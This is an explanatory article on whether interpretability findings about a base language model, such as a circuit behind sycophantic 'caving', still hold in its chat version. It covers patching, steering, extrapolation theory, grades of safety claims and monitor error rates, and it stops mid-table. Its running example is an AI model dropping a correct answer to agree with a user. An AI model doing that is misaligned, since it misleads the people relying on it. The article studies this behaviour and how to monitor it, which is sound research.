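# What evidence justifies applying a mechanism found in a base language model to a chat model

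## Base models, chat models and what a claim about a mechanism says

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Much of the work on language models studies *base models*, which have learned only to continue text. Developers train base models further to make *chat models*, the assistants people use. A safety argument about an assistant may therefore rely on a mechanism found in its base model. This assumes that the mechanism still works after the further training, which depends on what that training does and on the exact claim made about the mechanism.

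*Pretraining* produces a base model. The developer runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights so that each next token (a word or a piece of one) becomes more probable given the tokens before it. Formally, training lowers the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$. The resulting model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because questions also follow one another in exam papers.

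*Post-training* is all the training that follows pretraining, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example conversations with good assistant replies. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, and training favours those that score well. The score may come from a second model that imitates human raters, or from a program that checks, for example, whether a sum is right. A *checkpoint* is the model's weights saved at any point along the way. The open Tulu-3 models went through these three stages in this order. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) point out in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that Meta separately made its own chat model from the same base as Tulu-3, Llama-3.1-8B. Several chat models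 can therefore come from one base model, and a mechanism that survives in one of them need not survive in another.

Chat models also use a *chat template*, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Post-training trains the model extensively on these markers, which are usually rare or missing in pretraining text. The two models therefore receive the same question with different text around it.

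### Inside the network

Base and chat model normally share one architecture, the transformer, and differ only in their weights. At each token position a transformer holds a vector of numbers, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds something to it. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

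where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output has gone in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it.

The attention part of a layer has several *attention heads*, which move information between positions. A head gives each available position a weight, combines information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Separate matrices determine where a head draws from and what it copies, so training can in principle change one without changing the other. The *MLP layers* work on one position at a time. They transform the information there and often add stored facts. After the last layer, a final matrix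 turns the stream into *logits*, one score for each possible next token.

Researchers often describe the contents of the stream by *directions*. A direction is a vector $v$ whose projection $v^\top h$ tracks some concept, or which changes a behaviour when added to $h$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey). Networks also seem to represent more concepts than the stream has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap and a single neuron responds to several unrelated things.

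A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that separates the overlapping directions. It rewrites each activation as $h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$, where the $d_i$ are learned directions, called *features*, and only a few of the strengths $z_i$ are nonzero. Researchers train it on activations from one model running on one body of text. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the features depend on that text. The reconstruction is never perfect, so an analysis that uses only the features misses whatever the SAE failed to capture.

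### Intervening on a computation

Suppose a model gets the question "Which planet has the shortest year, (A) Mercury or (B) Venus?" and answers A. Now the user adds one sentence, "I think the answer is B", and the model answers B. Gupta and colleagues call this switch *caving*. It is a simple form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Let $D$ be the logit of A minus the logit of B at the last token of the prompt, and say that $D$ is 3 on the plain question and −1 with the suggestion. (These numbers are invented.)

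*Activation patching* locates the activations behind that drop of 4. The researcher runs the model on the plain question and saves its activations, then runs it on the question with the suggestion, this time overwriting the output of one attention head at the last token with the saved value. Everything downstream proceeds as usual. If $D$ now comes out at 2, the patch has recovered

$$\frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 0.75$$

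of the drop, so a good deal of the suggestion's influence passes through this head. A sweep over all heads gives a map of the ones that matter.

The patch can also be done in reverse, by inserting the head's output from the suggestion run into the plain run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two procedures are not symmetric. Suppose two heads carry the suggestion and either alone can switch the answer to B. Resetting one of them in the suggestion run changes nothing, because the other still switches the answer, but inserting the output of just one into the plain run does switch it. If the switch requires both heads, resetting one prevents it and inserting the output of one has no effect. Resetting a head therefore tests whether it is necessary for caving, and inserting its output tests whether it is sufficient. Backup heads complicate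 these tests further in some networks, because they do little until a researcher disables the usual head and then partly take over its function.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric, or of how to corrupt the prompt, can change which components look important. A comparison between a base model and a chat model therefore has to use the same metric and corruption method for both, or an apparent difference between the models may come from the measurement.

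*Ablation* is less selective because it removes everything a head contributed, by replacing the head's output with zeros or with its average over many texts. In the example, that could include information about which letter belongs to which planet, and the model would then fail for reasons unrelated to the user's opinion. Researchers can also ablate a direction by replacing $h$ with $h - (\hat v^\top h)\,\hat v$, where $\hat v$ is the unit vector in that direction.

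*Steering* adds a direction instead of removing one. Take the average activation over many questions that carry the suggestion "B", subtract the average over the same questions without it, and call the difference $v$. Then run the model with

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v.$$

If $v$ carries the suggestion's influence, a positive $\alpha$ should push the model towards B on a plain question, and a negative $\alpha$ should restore A when the suggestion is present. Success shows that the direction influences the answer. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally produces the answer because, as Barez and colleagues note, an added vector can act on several features at once or work through a pathway that has little to do with the normal one.

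### The parts of a mechanism claim

Experiments like these might lead to the sentence "the model caves because two heads in layer 17 copy the suggested letter to the answer position". (The layer is invented too.) That is a claim about a *mechanism*, meaning internal parts and the causal path by which they produce a behaviour. When the description names heads and MLP layers and the connections between them, researchers call it a *circuit*. The sentence bundles four assertions:

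1. what the activations represent, here that the user has named option B;
2. which components carry it, here two particular heads and whatever feeds them;
3. what it causes, here a fall in $D$ of a certain size, large enough to turn A into B;
4. on which inputs all this happens.

Different experiments test different parts of a claim about a mechanism. A *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, can show that the residual stream contains the suggested letter, but not whether any later part of the model uses it. Patching tests the components and their effect. Steering can support the claimed effect while leaving it quite unclear which heads produce it in a normal run. Sharkey and colleagues therefore prefer descriptions that cover both what activates a component and what its activation causes.

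The input part is easy to forget because papers often state it only in the methods section. Patching results hold for the prompts used to produce them, and Heimersheim and Nanda say explicitly that such results support no claim about behaviour on other prompts. If every test prompt was a plain-text multiple-choice question with one wording of the suggestion, the claim covers only prompts of that kind, which excludes prompts in a chat template.

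The third part is also inexact. According to the survey by Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in its target behaviour. So something else usually contributes to the behaviour even in the base model, and post-training could build on that as easily as on the circuit. They also limit every such explanation to the checkpoint on which it was validated.

### What post-training can do to a mechanism

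A rough picture from *TuCo* (2025), a paper on measuring how much fine-tuning contributes to individual responses, helps here. Treat the base model as a set of circuits $\mathcal C_1$ that all add to the residual stream, and suppose that fine-tuning creates further circuits $\mathcal C_2$. One layer of the fine-tuned model then computes

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \sum_{c\in\mathcal C_1} c(x_\ell,\ell) + \sum_{c\in\mathcal C_2} c(x_\ell,\ell).$$

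In this picture the old circuits keep their weights, but their input $x_\ell$ now includes whatever the new circuits added in earlier layers, so their behaviour can still change. Real post-training also changes the old weights. Five outcomes are possible for a given mechanism, and they can occur in combination.

Post-training may keep the mechanism. In that case, the two heads still copy the suggested letter with about the same effect on the same prompts, and all four parts of the claim hold for the chat model.

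Post-training may strengthen or weaken the mechanism, which would make the stated effect, or at least its size, wrong. Suppose it weakens the two heads so that the suggestion lowers $D$ by 2.5 instead of 4. On the planet question $D$ then ends at 0.5, so the model answers A, and a test that looks only at answers finds no caving. The mechanism still has more than half its old strength, and it would still change the answer on a question where $D$ started out lower.

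The trigger may also change. The heads might respond to an opinion in the user's turn but ignore the same sentence inside a quoted document, or they might respond to hints that had no effect on the base model. Either change would make the input part of the claim false. Rerunning the old plain-text prompts on the chat model can miss the change completely, because the heads may still respond to those prompts as they did before.

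The computation may also move. If heads in layer 20 now do what heads in layer 17 did in the base model, the behaviour stays the same, but the part of the claim that names the components is false, and ablating the old heads has no effect. Directions can move too. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A vector from before the rotation would then have no particular meaning. Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so a rotation of the whole stream seems unlikely, but individual directions can turn. The chat model then still represents the suggestion, but along a different vector, and a monitor that uses the old vector gives wrong readings.

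The last possibility is a bypass, in which the mechanism stays in place but no longer decides the output. The heads still copy the letter, but a later layer cancels it or another route determines the answer before the copied letter can affect it. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a paper on how a small decision model comes to rely on names as a shortcut, lists earlier reports of fine-tuning that bypassed a capability without deleting it, alongside reports of a thin wrapper over intact capabilities and of a circuit that grew stronger. A bypass makes the part of the claim about the effect false, while the parts about content and components remain true. This is hard to detect because a probe for the suggested letter works as well as before and the heads show their old attention patterns. Only an intervention in the chat model would show that the heads no longer affect the output, and only for the prompts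 tested, since they may still affect it on others.

Post-training can also add a second mechanism that makes the model cave. All four parts of the claim about the first mechanism would still be true, but that mechanism would no longer be the only way the model caves, which people tend to assume when they read a mechanism finding.

### Why researchers start from the base model

Because so much can change between a base model and its chat version, researchers often study the chat model directly, but there are practical reasons to start from the base model. Developers of many commercial assistants do not release the weights, while open base models are plentiful. Some, such as the Pythia suite, come with checkpoints from throughout pretraining and a public training corpus, so researchers can track how a mechanism forms. Experiments on a base model with plain text are also cleaner, because there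 is no assistant persona or chat template to control for. Finally, an SAE usually has more parameters than the layer it describes, and a full analysis needs one for each layer, so researchers have a strong incentive to reuse existing SAEs, which were often trained on a base model.

Safety claims are about the chat model because that is what developers deploy. Many of the behaviours they cover, such as refusing a harmful request or flattering the user, also require a user and an assistant, which in a base model are just two speakers in a document it might be continuing. The claims vary in strength. The weakest is that a mechanism is present in the chat model and affects its answers on the prompts tested. A stronger claim is that reading the mechanism will predict the behaviour, or that changing it will control the behaviour. The strongest is that the chat model has no other way to produce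 the behaviour.

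## When a finding in one model is a reason to believe it of another

Philosophers of science use the term *extrapolation* for applying a finding from one system to another. Toxicologists extrapolate when they test substances on rats to learn about people, and economists do so when they try a policy in one region before recommending it for the next. Much of what philosophers have worked out about extrapolation applies to base and chat models. These models are a fairly favourable case for it, because the chat model is made by further training the base model and the two usually share an architecture.

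### What counts as the same mechanism

Claiming that a mechanism carried over to a chat model requires a way to tell whether the chat model has the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five "axes of correspondence", or ways in which parts of two networks can match. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells across animals by their function, gene expression, timing and connections. Trott writes about language models in general, so applying the axes to a base model and its chat version extends his scheme a little.

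Trott thinks *function* is probably the only axis on which two circuits must agree to count as doing the same thing. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence. In the caving example, two heads of the base model copy the suggested letter to the answer position. The chat model matches on function if any of its heads do this.

*Position* is a component's layer or relative depth. The pair matches on position if, for example, the copying heads are in layer 17 of both models. Trott points out that head numbers are arbitrary across independently trained models, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two of them. But a chat model starts from the base model's weights, so each of its heads began as the base model's head with the same number. If the copying happens elsewhere in the chat model, post-training probably moved it.

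The *relational* axis concerns how a component interacts with others. Trott's example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the circuit predicts B. It needs one head that looks at the previous token and a later head that uses the result. In a chat model, the copying heads might keep their position and function but take their input from a new head that responds only to opinions in the user's turn. The copying heads in the two models would then match on function and position but not on relations, and the mechanism would have a different trigger.

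*Configuration* means a particular region or geometric structure in the space of weights or activations. For example, the direction that carries the suggested letter could be the same in the base and chat models. A monitor that reads this direction depends on that match, but a claim about which heads do the copying could be true without it.

The *developmental* axis concerns when a component appears during training. A base model and its chat version share all of pretraining, so comparing them on this axis is informative only for post-training. With checkpoints from each stage of post-training, a researcher could find out whether the copying heads change during supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and whether they change at the same stage in Tulu-3 as in Meta's own chat model from the same base.

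Trott tested development and position on a very simple component, the *1-back head*, which directs attention from each token to the one just before it. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size came in nine versions with different random seeds, meaning that the same training recipe began from different random numbers. At 16 checkpoints he ran every model on ten English stories and scored each head $h$ on each sentence by

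$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $A_h(i,j)$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from token $i$ to token $j$. A head that only ever looks one token back scores 1.

Strong 1-back heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps (roughly 2 billion tokens). A single curve over training time explained 95% of the variation in each model's top score, across all sizes and seeds. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The heads' location was much less consistent than their timing. In the 14-million-parameter models, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

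So even models with the same architecture and data can develop the same kind of head in different places. This is a reason not to assume that head numbers carry over from one developer's model to another's. It is weaker evidence about base and chat pairs, because the experiment used only base models and none inherited its weights from another. Trott also measured only where the heads attend. He acknowledges that he did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions, which leaves out function, the one axis he treats as necessary. He chose 1-back heads partly because attending to the previous token obviously helps predict the next one, so almost any language model should learn to do it. Caving and refusal are less closely tied to the pretraining objective, and there is less reason to expect their mechanisms to be as similar across models.

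### Predicting the size of an effect

Matching on these axes does not settle how strongly a mechanism affects the chat model. Causal inference has an exact result about effect sizes, which Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, introduce with two cities. Researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment in every age group. They want the effect in New York, where people are older on average and where nobody has run a trial. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the Los Angeles effect for each age group and weight it by New York's ages:

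$$P^*(y\mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z).$$

Here $do(x)$ means that an experimenter sets the treatment to $x$, $y$ is the outcome, $z$ is the age group, and the star marks New York. This formula, called a *transport formula*, combines experimental results from the first population with observational data from the second.

Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, derive it in a few steps, which show where the assumptions come in:

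$$\begin{aligned}
P^*(y\mid do(x)) &= \sum_z P^*(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z\mid do(x))\\
&= \sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z\mid do(x))\\
&= \sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line follows from the rules of probability. The step to the second line requires that the effect within each age group is the same in both cities, and the step to the third requires that the treatment does not change anyone's age.

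For a pair of language models, let $x$ be a patch to one attention head, let $y$ be the event that the patch changes the answer, and let $z$ record whether the model reads the prompt as a question from a user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patch has an effect of 0.8 on prompts that the base model reads this way, meaning that it changes the answer on 80% of them, and an effect of 0.1 on all others. The base model reads 30% of the prompts as a user's question. The chat model, after long training on conversations, reads 90% of them this way. The expected effects are

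$$\text{base: } 0.3\times 0.8 + 0.7\times 0.1 = 0.31,\qquad \text{chat: } 0.9\times 0.8 + 0.1\times 0.1 = 0.73.$$

The head works exactly as before, but its average effect more than doubles, so quoting 0.31 for the chat model would understate that effect by more than half.

The prediction of 0.73 depends on the second line's assumption that the effect within each kind of prompt is unchanged. Fine-tuning can easily break this assumption by altering the head or the layers around it. Suppose post-training weakens the effect on users' questions from 0.8 to one third. The chat model's average would be $0.9\times\frac13 + 0.1\times 0.1 = 0.31$, the same as the base model's. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that nothing had changed, even though two large changes had cancelled out.

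Pearl and Bareinboim use *selection diagrams* to make such assumptions explicit. These are causal graphs with an extra node $S$ that points at every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. The formula is valid if $z$, together with the treatment, separates $S$ from the outcome, a condition they call *S-admissibility*. It remains valid when $S$ points at $z$, because observing the second population reveals the new shares, but not when $S$ points directly at the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that if $S$ points at every variable, no information can pass from one population to the other. Post-training that updates every weight comes close to this case, unless there is separate evidence that it left some parts of the computation unchanged.

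Researchers can also go wrong by measuring the wrong $z$. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine researchers who record language skills because they cannot record age. If New Yorkers acquire those skills earlier in life, people with equal skills in the two cities differ in age, so they respond differently to the treatment. In language models, the effect depends on whether the model treats the text as a user's question, but researchers may be tempted to record whether the prompt uses the chat template, because that is easy to check. Suppose the base model, which has rarely seen the template's markers, treats half of the templated prompts as a user's question, and the chat model treats all of them that way. If the patch has its original effects of 0.8 when the model treats the text as a user's question and 0.1 when it doesn't, its average effect on templated prompts is 0.45 in the base model and 0.8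 in the chat model. The effect within a kind of prompt therefore differs between the models, although the head has not changed.

The step to the third line can fail too. A patch in an early layer may change whether later layers treat the prompt as a user's question, and the correct weights are then the shares under the patch, $P^*(z\mid do(x))$. In the medical version of this problem, $z$ is a biomarker that responds to the drug. Bareinboim and Pearl show that researchers can sometimes get these weights by observing the second population, provided that nothing else influences both the treatment and the biomarker. A researcher with the chat model's parameters could just apply the patch and measure the shares, but that is the kind of experiment on the chat model that the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

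### The extrapolator's circle

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, makes this a general objection to reweighting. Two populations can differ in how a variable is distributed, in how strongly it affects the outcome, and in which causal paths exist, but reweighting corrects only for the distribution. In one of his examples, extra tutoring may improve schoolwork in one population and harm it in another, where classmates stigmatise the pupils who need it. Adjusting for the amount of tutoring would then move the prediction in the wrong direction. In a chat model, a weakened head is a difference in strength, and a bypass or a new route to the behaviour is a difference in paths. To rule these out, a researcher would have to patch the head in the chat model on each kind of prompt, but that experiment would measure the head's effect in the chat model directly, so the base model's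 result would no longer be needed.

Extrapolation is useful only when people cannot learn enough by studying the target directly. To justify it, they must show that the system they studied and the target are alike in the relevant respects, which seems to require the knowledge of the target that they lack. If they already have that knowledge, it is unclear what the first study added. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

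Khosrowi also credits the problem to Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks, who wrote about animal experiments. Their *Causal Disanalogy I* (1996) examines the standard view that animals are "causal analog models" of human disease, meaning that what causes an illness in an animal is evidence about what causes it in people. They contrast such models with "hypothetical" ones, which only suggest ideas to test in people. *Evaluating animal models*, a later critique, considers this classification flawed but agrees that it drew attention to a real concern about extrapolation.

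A circuit found in a base model can serve as a hypothesis about the chat model without any assumption that the two are alike, and it can save a lot of work. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads to sweep, whereas testing a hypothesis about two of them takes two patches per prompt. But testing only those two heads cannot reveal a third that took over their function during post-training.

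Researchers cannot ethically feed a suspected poison to people, but they can patch a chat model whose weights are public. When they can run this direct experiment, it gives better evidence than any inference from the base model. The circle matters most when the developer keeps the weights private, when the experiment costs too much (for example, because it requires training new sparse autoencoders for every layer), or when the claim covers situations that nobody can test.

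People who cannot test the target may assume that a finding carries over unless they know of a relevant difference. Steel calls this *simple induction*. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott explains the objection that this rewards ignorance, since people who know less about two systems can name fewer differences and so make the inference more easily. A safety document that cites a base-model circuit without any experiment on the chat model relies on simple induction.

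### Comparing only the stages that are likely to differ

Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the mechanism stage by stage in the system they can study, then compare the two systems only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. Late stages are especially useful to compare because if every effect of the cause has to pass through one bottleneck, and the cause produces the same change there in both systems, any earlier differences did not prevent it.

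His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. So researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all of them. In the second phase mice detoxified the product very effectively, and rats and humans did not. In rats the product attached itself to DNA in liver cells and led to a characteristic mutation, which also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. The rat was therefore the better guide to humans, and nobody had to trace the whole process in a living person. (Khosrowi mentions that another philosopher, Julian Reiss, doubts that even this case escaped the circle.)

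The method partly works for caving. The model recognizes the user's sentence as the user's opinion, certain heads copy the letter, and the later layers then produce the answer. Two of these stages seem likely to differ in the chat model. Recognition may change because post-training teaches the model to treat the user's turn specially, and the later layers may have learned to cancel the copied letter. A researcher can check both in the chat model by varying where the opinion appears and by patching the copying heads, without repeating the full search for the circuit.

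The bottleneck argument helps much less. All components write to the residual stream, so the only point that every effect on the answer must pass through is the stream at the last token. If the user's suggestion still shifts the stream there towards the wrong answer, this shows that the suggestion causes caving, which was already visible in the answers, but not which heads were responsible. Steel's method, as Khosrowi explains, supports claims that one thing is causally relevant to another, but a mechanism claim also names the components.

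The method also requires knowing in advance where differences are likely. Toxicologists had decades of work on metabolism across species to guide them, while interpretability researchers have much less. *Deneb-Vritra* collects mixed reports, which do not show that any stage is safe to skip.

Khosrowi's main criticism concerns the kind of question asked. The aflatoxin researchers had already seen both the exposure and the cancers in people, and wanted to know whether one caused the other. He calls this *attributive* extrapolation. In *predictive* extrapolation, neither the cause nor the effect has occurred in the target yet. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and officials want to know whether they would also work in a second region, where nobody has ever had a net. People there might use the nets for fishing, and existing data from that region cannot settle this because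 they include no cases with nets. Whether particular heads are the reason a chat model caves, when it has already been seen to cave, is an attributive question and a relatively easy one. Many safety questions are predictive, because they concern behaviour the chat model has not shown, on inputs it has not received.

As a partial remedy, Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately. For example, researchers could expose mosquitoes from the new region to the insecticide before anyone there receives a net. Similarly, they could feed artificial inputs to a chat model's copying heads and check that the heads still copy. That would show that the heads work, but not that the model would ever use them in the situation of concern.

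### Four grades of safety claim

The evidence a researcher needs from the chat model depends on which of four grades of safety claim they are making: presence, monitoring, intervention or absence. The ordering is this reference's own, but the goals behind it are common. Sharkey and colleagues, for instance, list monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition, modifying mechanisms and predicting behaviour in unseen situations as separate aims of interpretability.

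A *presence claim* is the claim that the mechanism exists in the chat model and affects its behaviour on the tested inputs. Supporting it requires intervening in the chat model itself, on prompts in that model's chat template, and measurably changing the answer. A probe alone is not enough. The base-model study provides the list of attention heads to test.

A *monitoring claim* states that the mechanism can be used to predict, at a known error rate, when the chat model will show the behaviour. This requires labelled responses from the chat model itself, on inputs like those it will meet in use. Error rates from the base model do not carry over, even if the monitor works equally well on both models. Suppose that on both it catches 95% of caving and raises a false alarm on 1% of other answers. About 91% of alarms are correct if the base model caves on one question in ten, but only about 9%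 are correct if post-training reduces caving to one in a thousand. A monitoring claim does not strictly include a presence claim, since a signal can predict caving reliably without causing it. It ranks higher because people will act on individual readings, so the signal has to be right in each case.

To make an *intervention claim*, a researcher has to say how much the chat model's behaviour changes when someone changes the mechanism, and what else changes with it. The transport formula could give a first estimate of the size of the change in behaviour. To confirm the estimate, the researcher has to intervene in the chat model at several strengths, on prompts not used to choose the intervention, and test unrelated abilities for side effects. The intervention may also alter the system that the prediction described. In Steel's example, an irrigation project in a Malaysian village allowed two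 rice harvests a year and at first made everyone better off. Landowners then needed to harvest faster, so they rented machines, and the labourers lost wages. Similarly, a developer who retrains a chat model to weaken the copying heads may find that training has created another route to the same answers.

The strongest claim is an *absence claim*, which states that the chat model has no other route to the behaviour, or that it will not show the behaviour beyond the tested inputs. Successful tests of a known circuit cannot establish this, because there may be other circuits that nobody has found. A researcher would need either to account for everything in the chat model that can influence the behaviour or to prove a limit on how much the unexplained part can contribute. Base-model evidence is weakest here, because no study of the base model could find a route that post-training created.

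## Finding the circuit again in the fine-tuned model

When a chat model's weights are public, researchers can repeat the base-model experiment on the chat model. Fine-tuning can change a model's answers while leaving the computation behind them almost intact, so comparing the two models' answers, though easier, could miss a mechanism they share.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this in very small models. The researchers trained a transformer to count how often certain letters occur in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always occurred once more than *a*, so the model could go on counting *a* and add one. After this training, it did badly at reporting the number of *a*'s. But when the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons,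 it could count *a*'s again and became worse at its new task. They call such a small addition on top of an intact capability a *wrapper*.

Jain and colleagues found something similar in language models that write children's stories. One fine-tuning method reduced plot twists to 12% of stories, as few as in a model pretrained on stories without twists. After 30 steps of training to write twists again, the fine-tuned model put them in 44% or 56% of its stories, depending on the learning rate used to remove them, compared with 31% for the model pretrained without them. So a mechanism can survive after the behaviour has gone. But Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the counting models with learning rates ten or a hundred times lower than in pretraining, and at the higher rate the original computation sometimes changed. Chat training is also much more varied than either of these tasks, so whether a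 particular mechanism survived it has to be tested.

### The replication protocol

A replication has seven steps:

1. Take from the base-model study the components to test, the metric and the size of the expected effect, and fix them in advance.
2. Rewrite the prompts for the chat template, changing as little else as possible.
3. Keep the items that both models answer correctly when nothing misleads them.
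4. Run the same patch or ablation on the same components in both models.
5. Repeat it with equally many components chosen at random.
6. Search the chat model for a circuit from scratch and compare the result with the base model's circuit.
7. Report how much of the behaviour the circuit leaves unexplained.

Researchers need to choose which components to test before they see the chat model's results. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024 attention heads, and for almost any behaviour, some of them will have an effect. A researcher who looks at the results first can therefore usually find a few heads that seem to confirm the base-model study.

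Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, followed much of this protocol for caving, but in the opposite direction. They found the relevant heads in a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then looked for them in its base model. Their prompts show how hard it is to change only the model. In the original prompts, the user wrote "I believe the answer is (B)". A plain document doesn't make clear who "I" is, because the convention that distinguishes the user from the model comes from post-training. The researchers therefore gave the base model "The answer is (B)." and reran the chat model with the same wording inside its template. The two runs still differed in both weights and template. Running the chat model on the plain text as well would separate the two effects, because any remaining difference from the base model would have to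 come from the weights.

They started from 2,476 multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering. They kept a question if the model answered it correctly, still did so after they swapped the options' letters or texts, and then switched to a wrong option when the prompt endorsed it. The comparison used only questions that met these criteria in both models. Some screen of this kind is unavoidable, since a patch cannot restore a right answer that the model never gave. But requiring both models to switch narrows the claim, because it excludes every question on which only one of them does, and post-training may have changed the mechanism most on those questions.

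Running the same ablation in two models is also harder than it sounds. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models that judge statements true or false. Let a component's activation be $a(x)$ on a true statement and $a(x')$ on its false partner, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Overwriting the activation with any value $v$ then amounts to a dose

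$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, and a dose of 0 removes its information about truth. Patching in the activation from the opposite statement is always a dose of −1. Setting the activation to zero is a dose of $2m/\Delta$, which depends on the model. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the activation in the base model is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Zeroing it on the true statement is a dose of −3, beyond a complete reversal. If post-training lowers both activations by 3, to 1 and −1, the component carries the same information as before, but zeroing it is now a dose of 0. The ablation could then do much less damage in the chat model, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the component had become less important. Patching between matched prompts is better for comparing checkpoints because its dose stays the same.

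Intervening on random components shows how much damage an intervention does regardless of which components it targets. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports how ablating heads that attend to the previous token affects how often a model correctly continues a repeated sequence. In Pythia 1B, removing eight such heads lowered accuracy from 4.05% to zero, while accuracy was 4.40% with eight random heads removed. In OLMoE, another open model, removing the eight chosen heads lowered accuracy from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing eight random heads lowered it to 1.30%, so most of the drop did not depend on which heads were removed. Patching is more selective. In one of the caving experiments by Gupta and colleagues, patching random sets of heads recovered at most 0.034 of the effect.

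None of this can reveal a component that post-training added, so the protocol includes a fresh search. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) maps the circuit before and after post-training in models trained for reasoning. It labels the heads that appear only afterwards *emergent*, then sets them to zero to see whether performance on the task falls. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The heads that represent the task set by a prompt largely overlap between the versions and have comparable effects, but the chat version has more of them for most tasks. A researcher who tested only the heads found in the base model would confirm those and miss the added ones.

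### Measuring agreement between circuits

Circuit searches treat heads and MLP layers as *nodes* and the connections between them as *edges*. Once a search has produced a circuit $C$ in a model $M$, its *faithfulness* is the share of the model's performance that the circuit reproduces by itself. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, write it as

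$$\text{Faithfulness} = \left(1 - \frac{|F(M)-F(C)|}{F(M)}\right)\times 100\%,$$

where $F$ is performance on the task. The rest, up to 100%, is the share that the circuit leaves unexplained. Faithfulness compares a circuit with its own model, so two circuits can both be highly faithful and have little in common.

Comparing the circuits themselves needs another measure. The simplest is *Jaccard similarity*, the number of edges that the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It ignores how strong the edges are. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, a different group from the one that studied sycophancy, use a *circuit distance* that takes strength into account. They first measure the effect of each edge by patching it and recording how far the output moves. If edge $e$ has the effect $a_e$ at an earlier checkpoint and $b_e$ at a later one,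 the distance is the sum of all the changes:

$$CD = \sum_{e} |b_e - a_e|.$$

They also rescale the result so that tasks with larger outputs do not automatically have larger distances. The edges connect single weight matrices, a finer division than whole heads.

The three measures can give very different impressions of the same change. Take these invented effects for a caving circuit, and count an edge as part of the circuit if its effect exceeds 0.5:

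| Edge | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 to answer | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Head 2 to answer | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Head 3 to head 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Head 3 to head 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Head 4 to answer | 0.10 | 0.10 |

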